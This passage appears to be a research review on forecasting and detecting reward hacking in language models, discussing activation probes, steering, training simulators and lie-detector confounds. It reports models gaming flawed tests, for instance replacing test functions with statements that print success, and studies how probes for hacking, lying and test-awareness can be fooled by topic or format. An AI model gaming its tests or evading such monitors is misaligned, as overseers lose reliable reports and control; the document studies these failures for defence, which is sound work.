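Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on about 3,200 competition problems, using the incomplete test suite with its three exploits. The prompts contained only the problem statements, so the model had to discover the exploits itself. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the model's ability to judge whether a program solves the task, predict whether the flawed tests will accept it, and explain how a program could pass those tests without solving the task. They call these three abilities together PRIME (Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation).

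As one measure of each ability, they asked every checkpoint a question about the same candidate programs, and two judge models scored the answers from 0 to 5. They built a difference-in-means direction for each ability from activations at step 200, comparing those just before answers that scored at least 4 with those just before answers that scored at most 1. They applied these directions to all the earlier checkpoints.

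| Ability | Activation signal appears | Answers pass the threshold | Activation lead over sustained hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | step 22 | step 27 | 142 steps |
| Predicting what the tests accept | step 43 | step 47 | 121 steps |
| Explaining the exploit | step 96 | step 103 | 68 steps |

Sustained hacking began at about step 164, well after all three signals. But a model that is learning to program should get better at judging programs even if it never hacks. The gold pass rate was still rising at step 22 and didn't peak until about step 100. Only the last ability is specific to exploits, so 68 steps is the fairest estimate of the warning time.

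Signs of hacking appeared in the activations only four to seven steps before they appeared in the answers. That gap is too small to mean much, because the two measures use different scales and the timing of each depends on the threshold the researchers chose. The two measures should also move together, since each direction was built to separate high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones and the model gives its answer immediately after the reading. On held-out examples, the directions identified high-scoring answers with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90. The AUROCs were 0.81 to 0.86 for types of exploit left out when building the directions, which is some evidence that the method would work on a new exploit of a similar kind.

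A more serious problem is that the directions come from step 200, when roughly 65% of attempts were hacks. A developer watching a new run doesn't have that checkpoint. Directions from an earlier run in which the model learned to hack might work instead, but this would need testing on a second run.

Scores averaged over a whole checkpoint can also rise for reasons unrelated to exploits. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each fine-tuned on a different trait. For each version, it measures how far training moved the average activation on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of these shifts had positive cosine similarities, even pairs for behaviourally opposite traits, largely because every version moved along one shared axis. That axis accounted for about half the length of each shift. Even after it was removed, the shifts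 for opposite traits were no more opposed than those for random pairs. If reinforcement learning also moves activations along a shared axis, a score can rise merely because training is under way. Researchers can check for this by tracking the same score in a run where the model can't hack.

### What the forecast table uses

For their forecast, Beigi and colleagues combined the answers into a single score. They took a fixed set of hacked programs and calculated the share for which a checkpoint's answers scored at least 4 on all three abilities. They then sorted 200 checkpoints from before the onset of hacking by this score and by their current hack rate, and looked up the hack rate 20 steps later:

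| Score from the model's answers | Hacks in under 5% now | Hacks in 5–15% now | Hacks in 15–30% now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

In every column, a higher score goes with more hacking 20 steps later. Checkpoints that look clean but have a high score later hack more (37%) than checkpoints that already hack in 15–30% of attempts but have a low score (25%). So the score helps predict later hacking even when the current hack rate is known.

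However, this score comes from the model's answers. A score computed from its activations might give a similar table, since the directions predict the answers fairly well, but nobody has shown that it would.

The score may also predict hacking only because it tracks the training step. Both the score and the hack rate rise during training, so among checkpoints that rarely hack, those with high scores tend to be the later ones, which are closest to the point where hacking rises sharply. A forecast based only on the step number might be just as accurate. A better test would be to compare several runs at the same step and see whether those with higher scores start hacking sooner.

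The 200 checkpoints also presumably come from only a few runs, so there are far fewer independent cases than the number suggests.

In another experiment, Beigi and colleagues continued training three copies of the step-180 checkpoint, which hacked in 40% of attempts, leaving a different one of the three exploits open to each copy. After 60 steps, the open exploit made up 85% to 91% of each copy's hacks. Each copy's answers about its open exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before it used that exploit more. Because the copies started out identical and came to favor different exploits, the improvement probably reflects what each copy was about to do rather than just the passage of time. This still forecasts only which exploit a hacking model will use next, not whether an honest model will start hacking.

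The score from the answers also tracked how often the model gave misaligned responses to questions unrelated to coding. It explained 77% of the variation in that rate across checkpoints and began rising about 45 steps before the rate did. Again, several quantities were rising during the same training, so the correlation is weaker evidence than 77% would normally be.

### Knowledge that outlasts the hacking

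After 80 steps of gold reward, Beigi and colleagues' model hacked in only 3% of attempts, but its score was still near 0.73. After the flawed reward returned, hacking was back at 25% within 22 steps.

The paper compares these 22 steps with the 164 that the model needed the first time. But the 164 steps started from a model that had not yet discovered the exploits, while the 22 started from one that was still using them in 3% of attempts. The forecast table offers a closer comparison, because it includes high-scoring checkpoints that hacked in under 5% of attempts and had never passed the onset of hacking. After 20 steps, they were hacking in 37% of attempts on average. So the relapse was no faster than an ordinary first rise from a similar starting point.

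A 3% hack rate can also be enough on its own to cause a quick relapse. In Prime Intellect's story-writing test, a rewarded word that initially appeared in 1.56% of stories took 18 steps to reach half of them, while one that initially appeared in 0.31% took 45. The task and model were very different, so the numbers don't transfer, but the words' spread in that test couldn't have come from a strategy the model had retained.

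Still, the relapse counts in favour of the score, which had stayed high while the hack rate alone suggested that the model had mostly lost its tendency to hack. The score could have stayed high because the model still understood the exploits, because it was still inclined to use them, or both. The questions can't distinguish these explanations. In each one, the model is shown a hacked program and asked whether the program has some way to pass the tests despite failing the task, which an honest code reviewer would also answer correctly.

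A comparison between models at the end of training suggests that one model can understand hacks better than another but use them less often. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score for understanding, 0.82, but hacked in only 48% of attempts. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.78 and hacked in 65%. Beigi and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training partly held back the hacking.

An experiment could separate knowledge from inclination by teaching a fresh model about the exploits through documents, without rewarding it for using them, and then training it with the flawed reward. If that model began hacking as quickly as the one trained on gold reward, knowledge would be enough to explain the relapse. For a fair comparison, the two models would have to start with the same hack rate.

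### A direction built before training

A direction can forecast hacking only if it exists before the training run it is meant to predict. Wu and Tang (2026) show that this is possible in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, another version of their work with sentences about shortcuts. They built their shortcut direction separately in the original model, a copy trained without access to the tests, and a copy that had learned to hack. The directions in both trained copies had cosine similarities of at least 0.99 with the original model's.

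This stability probably depends on the stage of training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows directions for character traits through pretraining, when a model first learns language. Directions from the earliest usable checkpoint had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. The directions changed most early in pretraining, and they continued to work through later stages of training.

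A probe can also become outdated even when the concept direction doesn't. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a check for this in a study that penalises models for high probe scores. The researchers train a probe on the original model's rollouts. After every ten updates, they run the same held-out rollouts through the current checkpoint and score them with both the old probe and a newly fitted one. If only the old probe fails, the model still represents the information, but differently. If both fail, a linear probe can no longer find it. The check is a way to keep a probe accurate, not a test of whether it can forecast hacking in an honest model, because the original model already looked up forbidden answers in 30% of episodes in the study's chess task.

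In Wu and Tang's experiment, the shortcut score rose with the hack rate when the model could rewrite the tests and stayed flat when it couldn't. Both models were going through reinforcement learning, so the one that couldn't rewrite the tests serves as the control that an activation forecast needs. Hacked rollouts also tended to score clearly higher than the others. If that comparison pools rollouts from the whole run, part of the gap may come from differences between early and late checkpoints, since most successful hacks came late.

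However, a score that rises along with hacking gives no warning. And Wu and Tang's models didn't begin as models without visible hacks. They studied Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard LeetCode problems. A program that compiled earned 0.5, and passing all the tests earned 3 more. The models could also replace the function that ran the tests, although nothing prompted them to. Training went through three phases, which recurred in five repeated runs for each model:

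- *Steps 0 to 10*: Many attempts rewrite the test function from the very first step, but mostly fail.
- *Steps 10 to 25*: The models rewrite the tests less often and try to solve the problems, with little success.
- *After step 25*: The models return to rewriting the tests, now replacing them with statements that simply print a success message, and hacking takes over.

The early attempts that Wu and Tang call failed hacks may not have been meant as cheating. In one of their examples, from step 5, Phi-4-mini writes a serious solution to a problem about comparing strings, then adds three tests of its own. One test expects the wrong result, so the program fails. This looks like ordinary programming practice, and the model may not have known that its tests would replace the official ones. Training could then have produced the exploit by rewarding programs whose own tests happened to be too weak.

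Under either reading, anyone sampling the model at step 0 would have seen the behaviour that later became the hack. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether activations can reveal a hack that is missing from the samples. It would help to know whether the shortcut score was already high during the first phase. A low score would support the innocent reading, but it would also mean that the direction failed to detect the behaviour that became the hack.

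### Reading the prompt

The token at which Wu and Tang read the direction matters for forecasting. They probably read it in the responses, as one passage in their paper implies, and not at the last token of the prompt. All attempts at a problem share the same prompt, so reading the direction there would give them identical scores. The training penalty applies only to attempts that score above the average for their problem, so with identical scores it would have had no effect. But one version of the penalty reduced Phi-4-mini's final hack rate from 99.9% to 24.9%.

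Prompt activations might help forecast a checkpoint's tendency to hack because they depend only on the checkpoint and the prompt, not on what the model writes in one attempt. For the same reason, they can't show which attempts at a problem will be hacks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* gives a reason to examine them. In that paper, adding a penalty for drifting from the original model on the prompt text kept hacking under 3% on three tasks, while ordinary training produced hack rates of up to 100%. Swapping prompt activations between models could also transfer or reduce hacking. If learning to hack partly means learning to read the task differently, prompt activations might change before many hacks appear, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

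A small negative result with Qwen2.5-0.5B shows that a good probe may add little. The model had to evaluate arithmetic expressions, and the grader had a planted bug that made it also accept the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. At first the model never produced this wrong answer, so training had nothing to reinforce. The prompts were then changed to include the wrong answer as a "previous attempt", along with an example of copying it, and the expressions were made longer. Within about five training steps, the hack rate went from 0 to 100%.

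A probe trained on the resulting checkpoint separated hacks from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998. But comparing the model's answer with the number in the prompt identified every hack, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe scored 0.565, close to chance. The experiment used a single run of a very small model, and this exploit was unusually easy to recognise in the output.

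The most interesting result for forecasting came before the hints. The same starting model never found the exploit under one set of prompts and abandoned arithmetic within five steps under another. An activation reading on neutral text would have been identical in both cases. A forecast would have to be based on the prompts the model will train on, and it would still depend on the assumption that the model can find the exploit.

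The same experiment also included an attempt to produce a less obvious hack by requiring several lines of working before an answer could earn any reward. The model could have written false working that led to the wrong answer, but it never did, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. A probe would be most useful when a hack is disguised, but training can't reinforce a disguised hack that the model never samples.

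### The same model under different training

Wu and Tang also trained the models on easy and medium problems instead of medium and hard ones. Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still did. Both models returned to hacking sooner when the researchers reduced the rewards for honest solutions by limiting how many correct attempts could contribute to each update.

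A standard formula helps explain this. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use it for an idealised form of training that maximises the reward r minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model π₀. The best possible model for a given prompt satisfies

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

so the starting probability of each response y is multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. In Wu and Tang's task, a successful hack and a correct solution both earn 3.5. They get the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same as before training.

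For example, if a model initially solves a problem in 20% of attempts and hacks it in 0.1%, hacks end up as about 0.5% of its successful attempts. If the initial hack rate is the same but the model solves the problem only once in a million attempts, hacks end up as 99.9%. Actual training doesn't reach this optimum, and what a model learns on one problem affects its behaviour on others. But even in this idealised case, a forecast must account for the model's initial chances of both solving the problem honestly and hacking it.

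*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence that the training matters. It covers 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems, with two kinds of exploit and two sizes of Qwen3 model, and defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach onset. The same starting model could reach onset at very different times depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem. Starting with easy problems tended to bring onset sooner. More attempts per problem also tended to bring it sooner, presumably because a rare hack then had more chances to appear and earn a reward.

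This complicates Prime Intellect's finding that rarer words took longer to spread. That comparison varied the word but kept most of the training the same. When the training also varies, the starting rate is not enough to predict the order.

Deng and colleagues then built a forecast without activations. Their simulator assigns each training problem three probabilities, for a correct solution, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it samples a set of attempts from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities for the problems drawn and related ones. It learns the size of these adjustments from a few earlier runs.

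A simulator fitted on ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted the onset of hacking for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training plans. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual order was 0.85. Using five real runs of each plan to predict the median onset of five others did worse, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

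Five real runs did poorly because identical plans can lead to hacking at quite different times, depending on which attempts the model happens to sample. No probe of the starting checkpoint, however good, can predict these differences. An activation forecast should therefore give a range of likely onset times, as the simulator does, and researchers should judge it over repeated runs.

The simulator sets a demanding standard for activation readings, but it needs previous runs in the same environment with the same problems, and a detector for the hacks. It also estimates the starting probabilities from samples, so if a behaviour never appears in them, the simulator substitutes a small positive number, whether the true chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion. An activation reading that could distinguish these cases would give the simulator information it lacks. EleutherAI's importance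 sampling is an attempt to estimate the true chance from the model's outputs.

### Forecasting from the training data

Researchers have also used directions in activation space to predict how a training set will change a model before training on it. The best-known method uses persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. It compares the training set's answers with the model's own answers to the same prompts by projecting both onto the trait's direction. If the training answers score much higher, fine-tuning on them will probably strengthen the trait.

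Bhalla and colleagues apply a related idea to preference data, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one for each prompt. They use sparse autoencoder features to find concepts significantly more common in one set of answers than in the other. Each concept is a hypothesis about what the model will learn. With this method, they found that training on Dolci, an open dataset, made a model easier to talk into harmful answers. In a separate test, rewriting the examples for only 5% of prompts to show a trait such as overconfidence was enough to teach Llama-3.1-8B that trait.

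Reinforcement learning has no finished training set to inspect, because the model generates its own examples during training. A developer could instead compare high-reward and low-reward rollouts from a current batch. If the high-reward rollouts scored higher on a reward-hacking direction, the next updates would probably push the model further in that direction. The comparison might reveal a rising tendency while hacks were still a small minority. But if the batch contained no hacks, it would reveal no more than ordinary sampling does, unless honest-looking attempts that are close to hacking also scored higher.

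Predictions of this kind also assume that training moves a model along the chosen direction, which may not hold. In the comparison of 24 fine-tuned models, grouping traits by how training shifted the activations only partly matched the groups that *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* found in the models' behaviour. Traits that were opposites in behaviour did not always move the activations in opposite directions. This result comes from one layer and an early version of the dataset. It also relies on the average shift over neutral prompts, and a direction built for a particular trait may work better.

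### Comparing models before training

The most direct way to test a forecast would be to read the activations of several models before reinforcement learning, train them all the same way, and compare each model's readings with its later hack rate. No published study appears to have done this.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) uses a similar design to test whether a model's activations on a set of test questions, recorded before fine-tuning, can predict how well aligned its answers will be afterwards. The researchers summarise the activations for each question and fit a linear model that uses only a few of these summary values. But the model is fine-tuned to imitate examples from a narrow domain, and the study predicts which questions will get misaligned answers, not which of several models is most likely to start reward hacking.

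Models seem to differ enough to be worth comparing. When EleutherAI fine-tuned models on a set of exploits, the GPT-OSS models became much more likely to use exploits they had not trained on. Qwen 3 models improved significantly on such exploits only when the prompt explicitly asked them to hack. If a reading taken before the fine-tuning tracks a general readiness to take up hacking, it should differ between the two families.

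The families' raw scores would be hard to compare because each model has its own activation space, so a score of 2 in one model has no fixed meaning in another. Researchers could standardise each score against the same model's scores on ordinary coding, or compare several versions of one model that had different earlier training. They would also need a fair number of models, because a useless reading would put three models in the right order one time in six by chance. Beigi and colleagues' comparison shows how a small set can mislead. Among their Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the final score from the answers rose from 0.10 to 0.78 as the final hack rate rose from 8% to 65%. Llama 3 8B Instruct breaks that pattern, because it had the highest score but a hack rate of 48%.

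## Does the direction track the topic of cheating or the inclination to cheat?

Rollouts that contain a hack usually also discuss tests, graders and tricks at length. A direction built from them may respond to this subject whether or not the model is going to cheat, and an ordinary accuracy figure won't show the difference. If 90% of hacked rollouts and 20% of honest ones discuss some trick for passing the tests, a detector that scores 1 when such discussion is present and 0 otherwise would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.9 − 0.2)/2 = 0.85.

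### Cases that separate the two

The topic of cheating and the act come apart in at least four situations:

| Situation | Is cheating the topic? | Is the model cheating? |
|---|---|---|
| The model considers a hack and declines | Yes | No |
| The model reviews another programmer's hack | Yes | No |
| The model writes a story about a cheat | Yes | No |
| The model hacks without mentioning it | Not in the text | Yes |

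A direction that tracks the topic of cheating should score high in the first three cases, while one that tracks the inclination to cheat should score high only in the fourth. A direction built by subtracting activations on ordinary work from activations on hacks can fail this test, as in the two-number example, where a refusal and a quiet hack got the same score.

In the first situation, a high score for a refusal isn't always a mistake if the claim is about the model's tendency, because a model that often considers hacking and declines may be closer to hacking than one that never considers it. In the last situation, a model that hacks silently may still represent the topic internally, so this case only separates hacking from written discussion of it.

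Beigi and colleagues take all their readings while the model assesses prepared programs. No study seems to have compared a direction's score while a model reviews a hack with its score while the model writes one. Anthropic's false alarms on conversations about designing evaluations show that the topic of cheating can be mistaken for the inclination to cheat.

### Hacking and declining in the same rollouts

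Meek and colleagues have studied the first situation most closely, using their directions for hacking and for declining to hack. Their 103 rollouts show Qwen3.5-27B attempting ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of coding tasks with corrupted tests. The model could use tools and take up to 120 turns. GLM-5, the judge, identified hacking passages with an F1 of 0.784 against human labels.

Meek and colleagues judged the passages a second time to remove those that only discuss a hack, but they describe this step only for the directions they found by optimisation. This step and a length limit left 108 passages from 13 of the 24 training rollouts. The difference-in-means direction seems to use the original labels, so the hacking examples used to compute it may include some passages that only discuss hacks.

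The passages in which the model declines to cheat also come from the 42 hacked rollouts. The judge had instructions to label a passage as declining even if the model cheated later. The two sets of passages therefore can't differ in the model's lasting inclination to cheat or in how the rollout ended. The direction must separate them by something that changes within a rollout, which fits a momentary commitment better than a lasting inclination.

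The hacking and declining directions have a cosine similarity of 0.35, and Meek and colleagues tested whether a shared decision point explains it. They built a third direction, for closeness to an action, from reasoning turns with no hacking or declining. To do this, they compared tokens 20 to 60 places before the end with tokens more than 200 places before it, matched for depth in the turn. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.63 with the part that the hacking and declining directions share, so closeness to an action accounts for about 40% of that part's squared length (0.63² ≈ 0.4).

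The topic may account for some of the rest. The top ten J-lens words for the shared part included "fake" and "workaround", along with "anyway" and "hopefully". Subtracting the declining direction probably removed some of the topic along with the decision point. The final direction still had "trick" and "disguised" on its hacking side and "confirm" and "correct" on the other, so it may represent trickery in general.

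Without steering, the model hacked in 27% of 60 attempts at corrupted test tasks. Subtracting the direction cut this to 3% at the lowest strength and to 0% at the two highest. The model still solved 70% to 77% of the original, uncorrupted problems, compared with 75% without steering. Meek and colleagues don't report a comparison with random directions. Even that comparison wouldn't separate topic from inclination, because a model that can't represent the idea of a trick would also have trouble planning one.

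The optimised directions are more informative about whether the direction tracks the topic or the inclination. Training made sentences that commit to hacking less likely and six other sentences more likely, such as "I should not cheat here" followed by a plan to submit honestly. All six mention hacking, cheating or gaming the tests. Adding a direction trained this way reduced hacking to 0% at each of three strengths. The steered model may have discussed hacking more while doing it less, but the paper doesn't measure how often it discussed hacking.

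The directions also had some effect outside coding. Meek and colleagues tested 309 writing requests from School of Reward Hacks, each stating how the answer would be scored. Subtracting the difference-in-means direction at a strength of 24 lowered the hack rate from 42% to 28%. On the coding tasks, strengths of 2 to 8 had nearly eliminated hacking. Code vocabulary can't explain the transfer to writing requests, but the topic of grading can, because every request mentioned scoring.

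In a further test, the model wrote short stories in which a character is asked a direct question and has something to lose by answering honestly. In one, a man whose stereo failed after the warranty ended has to say whether it worked before he shipped it. Averaged over six stories, with 20 versions of each, the character lied 33% of the time without steering and 56% of the time with the strongest steering toward hacking. Equally strong steering away from hacking gave 27%, but the difference from 33% could be due to chance. In the story of a job candidate with an inflated résumé, steering away from hacking raised the lying rate from 70% to 90%.

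Meek and colleagues present this as generalisation and compare it with earlier findings that different kinds of misaligned behaviour are entangled. But a character lying in a story isn't the model cheating. A direction for the topic of trickery would also produce stories with liars, so this result supports the topic reading more than it supports a specific inclination to hack.

### How much the written reasoning gives away

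*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) provides a large set of hacks for testing detectors. It contains 331 command-line tasks with checkers that an agent can fool. Three frontier models were instructed to look for ways past the checkers, which produced 3,632 hacked runs. The dataset also includes 2,352 honest runs made without that instruction, and versions of the hacked runs in which a language model reworded the agent's messages to remove explicit mentions of hacking.

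*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* uses these reworded transcripts. Its detector, a separate network with about 14 million parameters, reads the text of a run, not the acting model's activations, so the results show what a detector can learn from the transcript. They matter for activation probes because the acting model's activations also depend on that text.

When the transcripts included the agent's reasoning, the detector had an AUROC of 0.95 and caught 83% of hacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the commands and their output, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the detector caught 9%. Part of this fall comes from giving the network a kind of transcript it had never seen in training, since a network trained from scratch on transcripts without reasoning reached 0.76 and caught 23%.

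A stronger detector's performance drops less when it can't see what the agent writes. In Bercovich and colleagues' own test, a GPT-5.4 judge's AUROC fell from 0.97 on full transcripts to 0.92 on commands and output alone, although the share of hacks it caught at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 82% to 44%. The full transcripts also contained the instruction to hack, which must have made the hacks easier to recognise. So the actions do contain evidence of hacking, but detectors identify it much more easily from what the agent writes.

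The same judge's scores show that the topic confound also occurs in text. Its median suspicion score was 0.05 for honest agents that weren't told to hack, and 0.94 for agents that were told to hack but earned no reward through a hack. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* describes the second group as agents that refused, but some may have tried to hack and failed, since about half earned no reward at all. Failed hacks could explain the high median only if they made up nearly all of these unrewarded runs, because the other half of the group solved the task legitimately.

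The small network did better on these agents. Its AUROC was 0.965 without them in the comparison and 0.947 with them, which implies about 0.93 against this group alone. Its training data included such agents as examples of not hacking. However, a language model had reworded the hacked transcripts and apparently not the honest ones, so the network could also have learned to recognise the rewording. That would have inflated its score and explain part of the fall when the reasoning disappeared.

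### What lie detectors turned out to detect

Researchers who build probes for lying have tested for confounds like these more thoroughly. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They tested whether eight published probes could distinguish the true answers from the false ones.

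When each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, most probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But the prompt alone gave away which answers were false. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same role-play prompt. They also built a test of obedience, in which the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong one follows it. For example, the model has to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]". These are some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

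| What the probe learned from | Own prompt | Shared role-play prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict given information | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

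Scores near 0 in the last column mean that a probe ranked obedient falsehoods as more truthful than disobedient truths. The bottom row shows the researchers' own probe. Its training data includes cases where the model must answer falsely to obey, so obedience no longer predicts truth in that data.

A reward-hacking probe could easily be detecting disobedience instead, because in most experiments a hack breaks an instruction and an honest solution follows it. Researchers could test this with tasks where the honest solution violates a harmless formatting rule, or where the user has given permission to hard-code the answers.

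A probe can pass the tests for known confounds and still fail. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the tests for obedience and the two other confounds that von Klinski and colleagues had isolated, how likely an answer is and whether it matches the character's beliefs. Yet it scored only 0.171 with the shared role-play prompt, so some unidentified confound must be affecting its score.

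That probe comes from *Did you lie?*, in which Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked whether lie detectors that work on prompted lies also work on lies a model learned in training. They fine-tuned 13 versions of two Qwen models to have a hidden belief or habit and deny it. One version assumes the user is female and translates accordingly, but claims not to know the user's gender. They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies classified correctly and the share of honest answers classified correctly. Guessing gives 0.5.

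The median score for the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 on prompted lying to 0.65 on trained lying. An earlier kind of probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52. A judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had kept only rollouts whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which favours such a judge. When they used a prompt to produce the same denials about the user's gender, their probe scored 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused the probe's decline. A reward-hacking direction built from prompted hacks might also fail on a model that learned to hack through reinforcement learning, the case that matters most for a latent tendency.

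Even a detector based on asking the model about itself can be sensitive to how the question is worded. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that rewording the follow-up question changed a probe's AUROC on a sabotage benchmark by up to 0.33 in a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by at most 0.06 in Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a follow-up question that helped detection on some datasets with Llama but hurt it with Qwen.

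Other results in *Telling FIBS* are more encouraging. Its probes, trained on about 153,000 examples of falsehoods, beat the text monitors on the sabotage benchmark for two of the three largest models. They also worked on deceptive answers with the reasoning removed. Large and varied training data may therefore produce a probe that isn't tied to one topic. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) also suggests this, because adding just four writing styles to the training data made probes work on new styles. But some of its probes responded to instructions to deceive, whether or not the model then deceived anyone. For reward hacking, the equivalent would be a probe that detects a prompt encouraging shortcuts, whether or not the model takes them.

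### Probes for awareness of being tested

A direction for "this is a test" can also track something more superficial, such as the prompt's format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe in the usual way, with benchmark questions as examples of testing and user chats as examples of ordinary use. When Devbunova rewrote user requests in the format of benchmark questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in an academic tone without the benchmark format had almost no effect.

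She then trained a second probe on both kinds of prompt in both formats, and the error fell to 7.2%. This is encouraging, but the test examples came from the same four sources as the training examples, so the probe could have learned to recognise each source instead of the idea of a test.

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) kept the tasks identical and varied only the sentences that present them as a test or as ordinary use, in 36 combinations. Directions built from the same wording and different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions built from different wordings. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family appeared either more or less aware of being tested, depending on the wording.

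In Noël's analysis, differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in the scores. Adding more wordings would have made comparisons much more reliable, but adding more tasks with the same wording would hardly have helped. Anyone ranking checkpoints or models by their inclination to hack might therefore get opposite rankings from two reasonable sets of examples. A study should build several directions from differently worded examples and check whether they agree.

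### What each control rules out

In the shuffled-label control, the researcher assigns the labels at random and trains the probe again. If the new probe still does well on held-out data, the test has a flaw, such as text shared between the training and test sets. Beigi and colleagues found that probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the topic, so a probe that detects only the topic would pass this control too.

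Scoring the same examples with random directions shows how well an arbitrary direction would do. Noël found that a direction with no information about testing still reproduced a substantial fraction of published scores. For reward hacking, the most useful comparison would be a direction for the topic of cheating, built by subtracting activations on ordinary text from activations on refusals, code reviews and stories that discuss cheating. If the hacking direction predicts hacks no better than this topic direction, there is no reason to think it represents more than the topic.

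Comparing a probe with a word-counting classifier trained on the same examples, like the one in Raghav's study of leaks, shows whether activations add information beyond the words. A probe that does better may still be detecting the topic, because a model can represent cheating whatever words the text uses. Jiang and colleagues' probe separated hacks from honest code when the code contained no telltale words, so those words can't explain the result, but the topic of cheating still could.

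Matched pairs, which compare a hacked and an honest answer to the same request, remove differences between tasks but not differences that come with the hack itself. *U-Space* (2026) uses 100 such pairs from School of Reward Hacks. In one, both answers explain photosynthesis, and the hacked one adds that it "deserves a high clarity score". The model hacks by talking about the score, so this pair can't separate the topic of cheating from the inclination to cheat. In a better pair, both answers would discuss the same trick, but the model would use it in only one.

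The two members of a pair can also match on the obvious features and differ on others. Wu and Tang sorted held-out pairs perfectly for all three of their concepts (shortcuts, deception and awareness of evaluation), so their result can't show which of the three matters when a model hacks.

Testing a probe on a kind of exploit left out of its training data shows whether it has learned only the code or vocabulary of particular tricks. This is less useful for showing whether the probe tracks the general topic of cheating, because a new exploit still involves tests and graders. The evaluation would be more informative if the held-out data also included honest work on the same subject, such as repairing a broken test suite at the user's request.

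Many experiments insert a prepared answer and read the activations as if the model had written it. The probe may then respond to how surprising the text is to the model. von Klinski and colleagues found that several lie probes got worse when the context made false answers more likely than true ones. Using only text that the model wrote avoids this problem, but the model usually hacks under different prompts, on different problems or at different stages of training than when it doesn't hack, and the probe may respond to those differences. A careful study would use both prepared and model-written text.

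None of these controls replaces scoring the four separating situations directly, which wouldn't require a huge dataset. With 100 refusals and 100 hacks from separate rollouts, a direction that doesn't distinguish them would have an AUROC between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of tests, so an AUROC of 0.7 would be clear evidence of a difference.

### Can the topic itself lead to cheating?

The topic confound may be harmless, because a model that is considering a hack is more likely to carry one out. A deliberate hack requires the model to represent the possibility. If a model considers hacking in 20% of its attempts and goes ahead in a quarter of those, a perfect topic detector would flag attempts with a 25% hack rate, five times the overall rate of 5%. Such a detector would be a useful alarm within a run.

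A direction that tracks the topic of cheating would be less useful for comparing models. Suppose one model considers hacking in 40% of attempts and goes ahead in 5% of those cases, while another considers it in 10% and goes ahead in half. The first model would look riskier on a topic reading, but it hacks in 2% of attempts and the second hacks in 5%. Safety training could easily produce a model like the first, which recognises many opportunities to cheat and turns most of them down.

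Cheating can be a prominent topic in a prompt even when the model rarely hacks. Meek and colleagues added a list of integrity principles to the prompt that described tricks such as hard-coding outputs and forbade them. On tasks outside the test set, the model cited the principles in 141 of 146 rollouts. On the test tasks, it hacked in 2% of attempts, compared with 27% without the principles. Most of that reduction disappeared when the user's message also claimed that any rule standing in the way of passing the tests didn't apply. The principles were in the prompt both times, so the hacking rate depended on whether the model treated the hacks as forbidden.

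This doesn't settle what happens when cheating is mentioned without a rule about it. An experiment could place a short text about cheating in an exam before some coding tasks and an equally long text about an ordinary exam before others. The cheating text shouldn't describe any trick that works on the coding tests, since that would also make the model better able to hack. If the baseline hack rate is 27%, detecting a rise to 37% would take about 340 rollouts in each group. At the three hours per rollout that Meek and colleagues report, the two groups together would take about 2,000 hours on one graphics processor.

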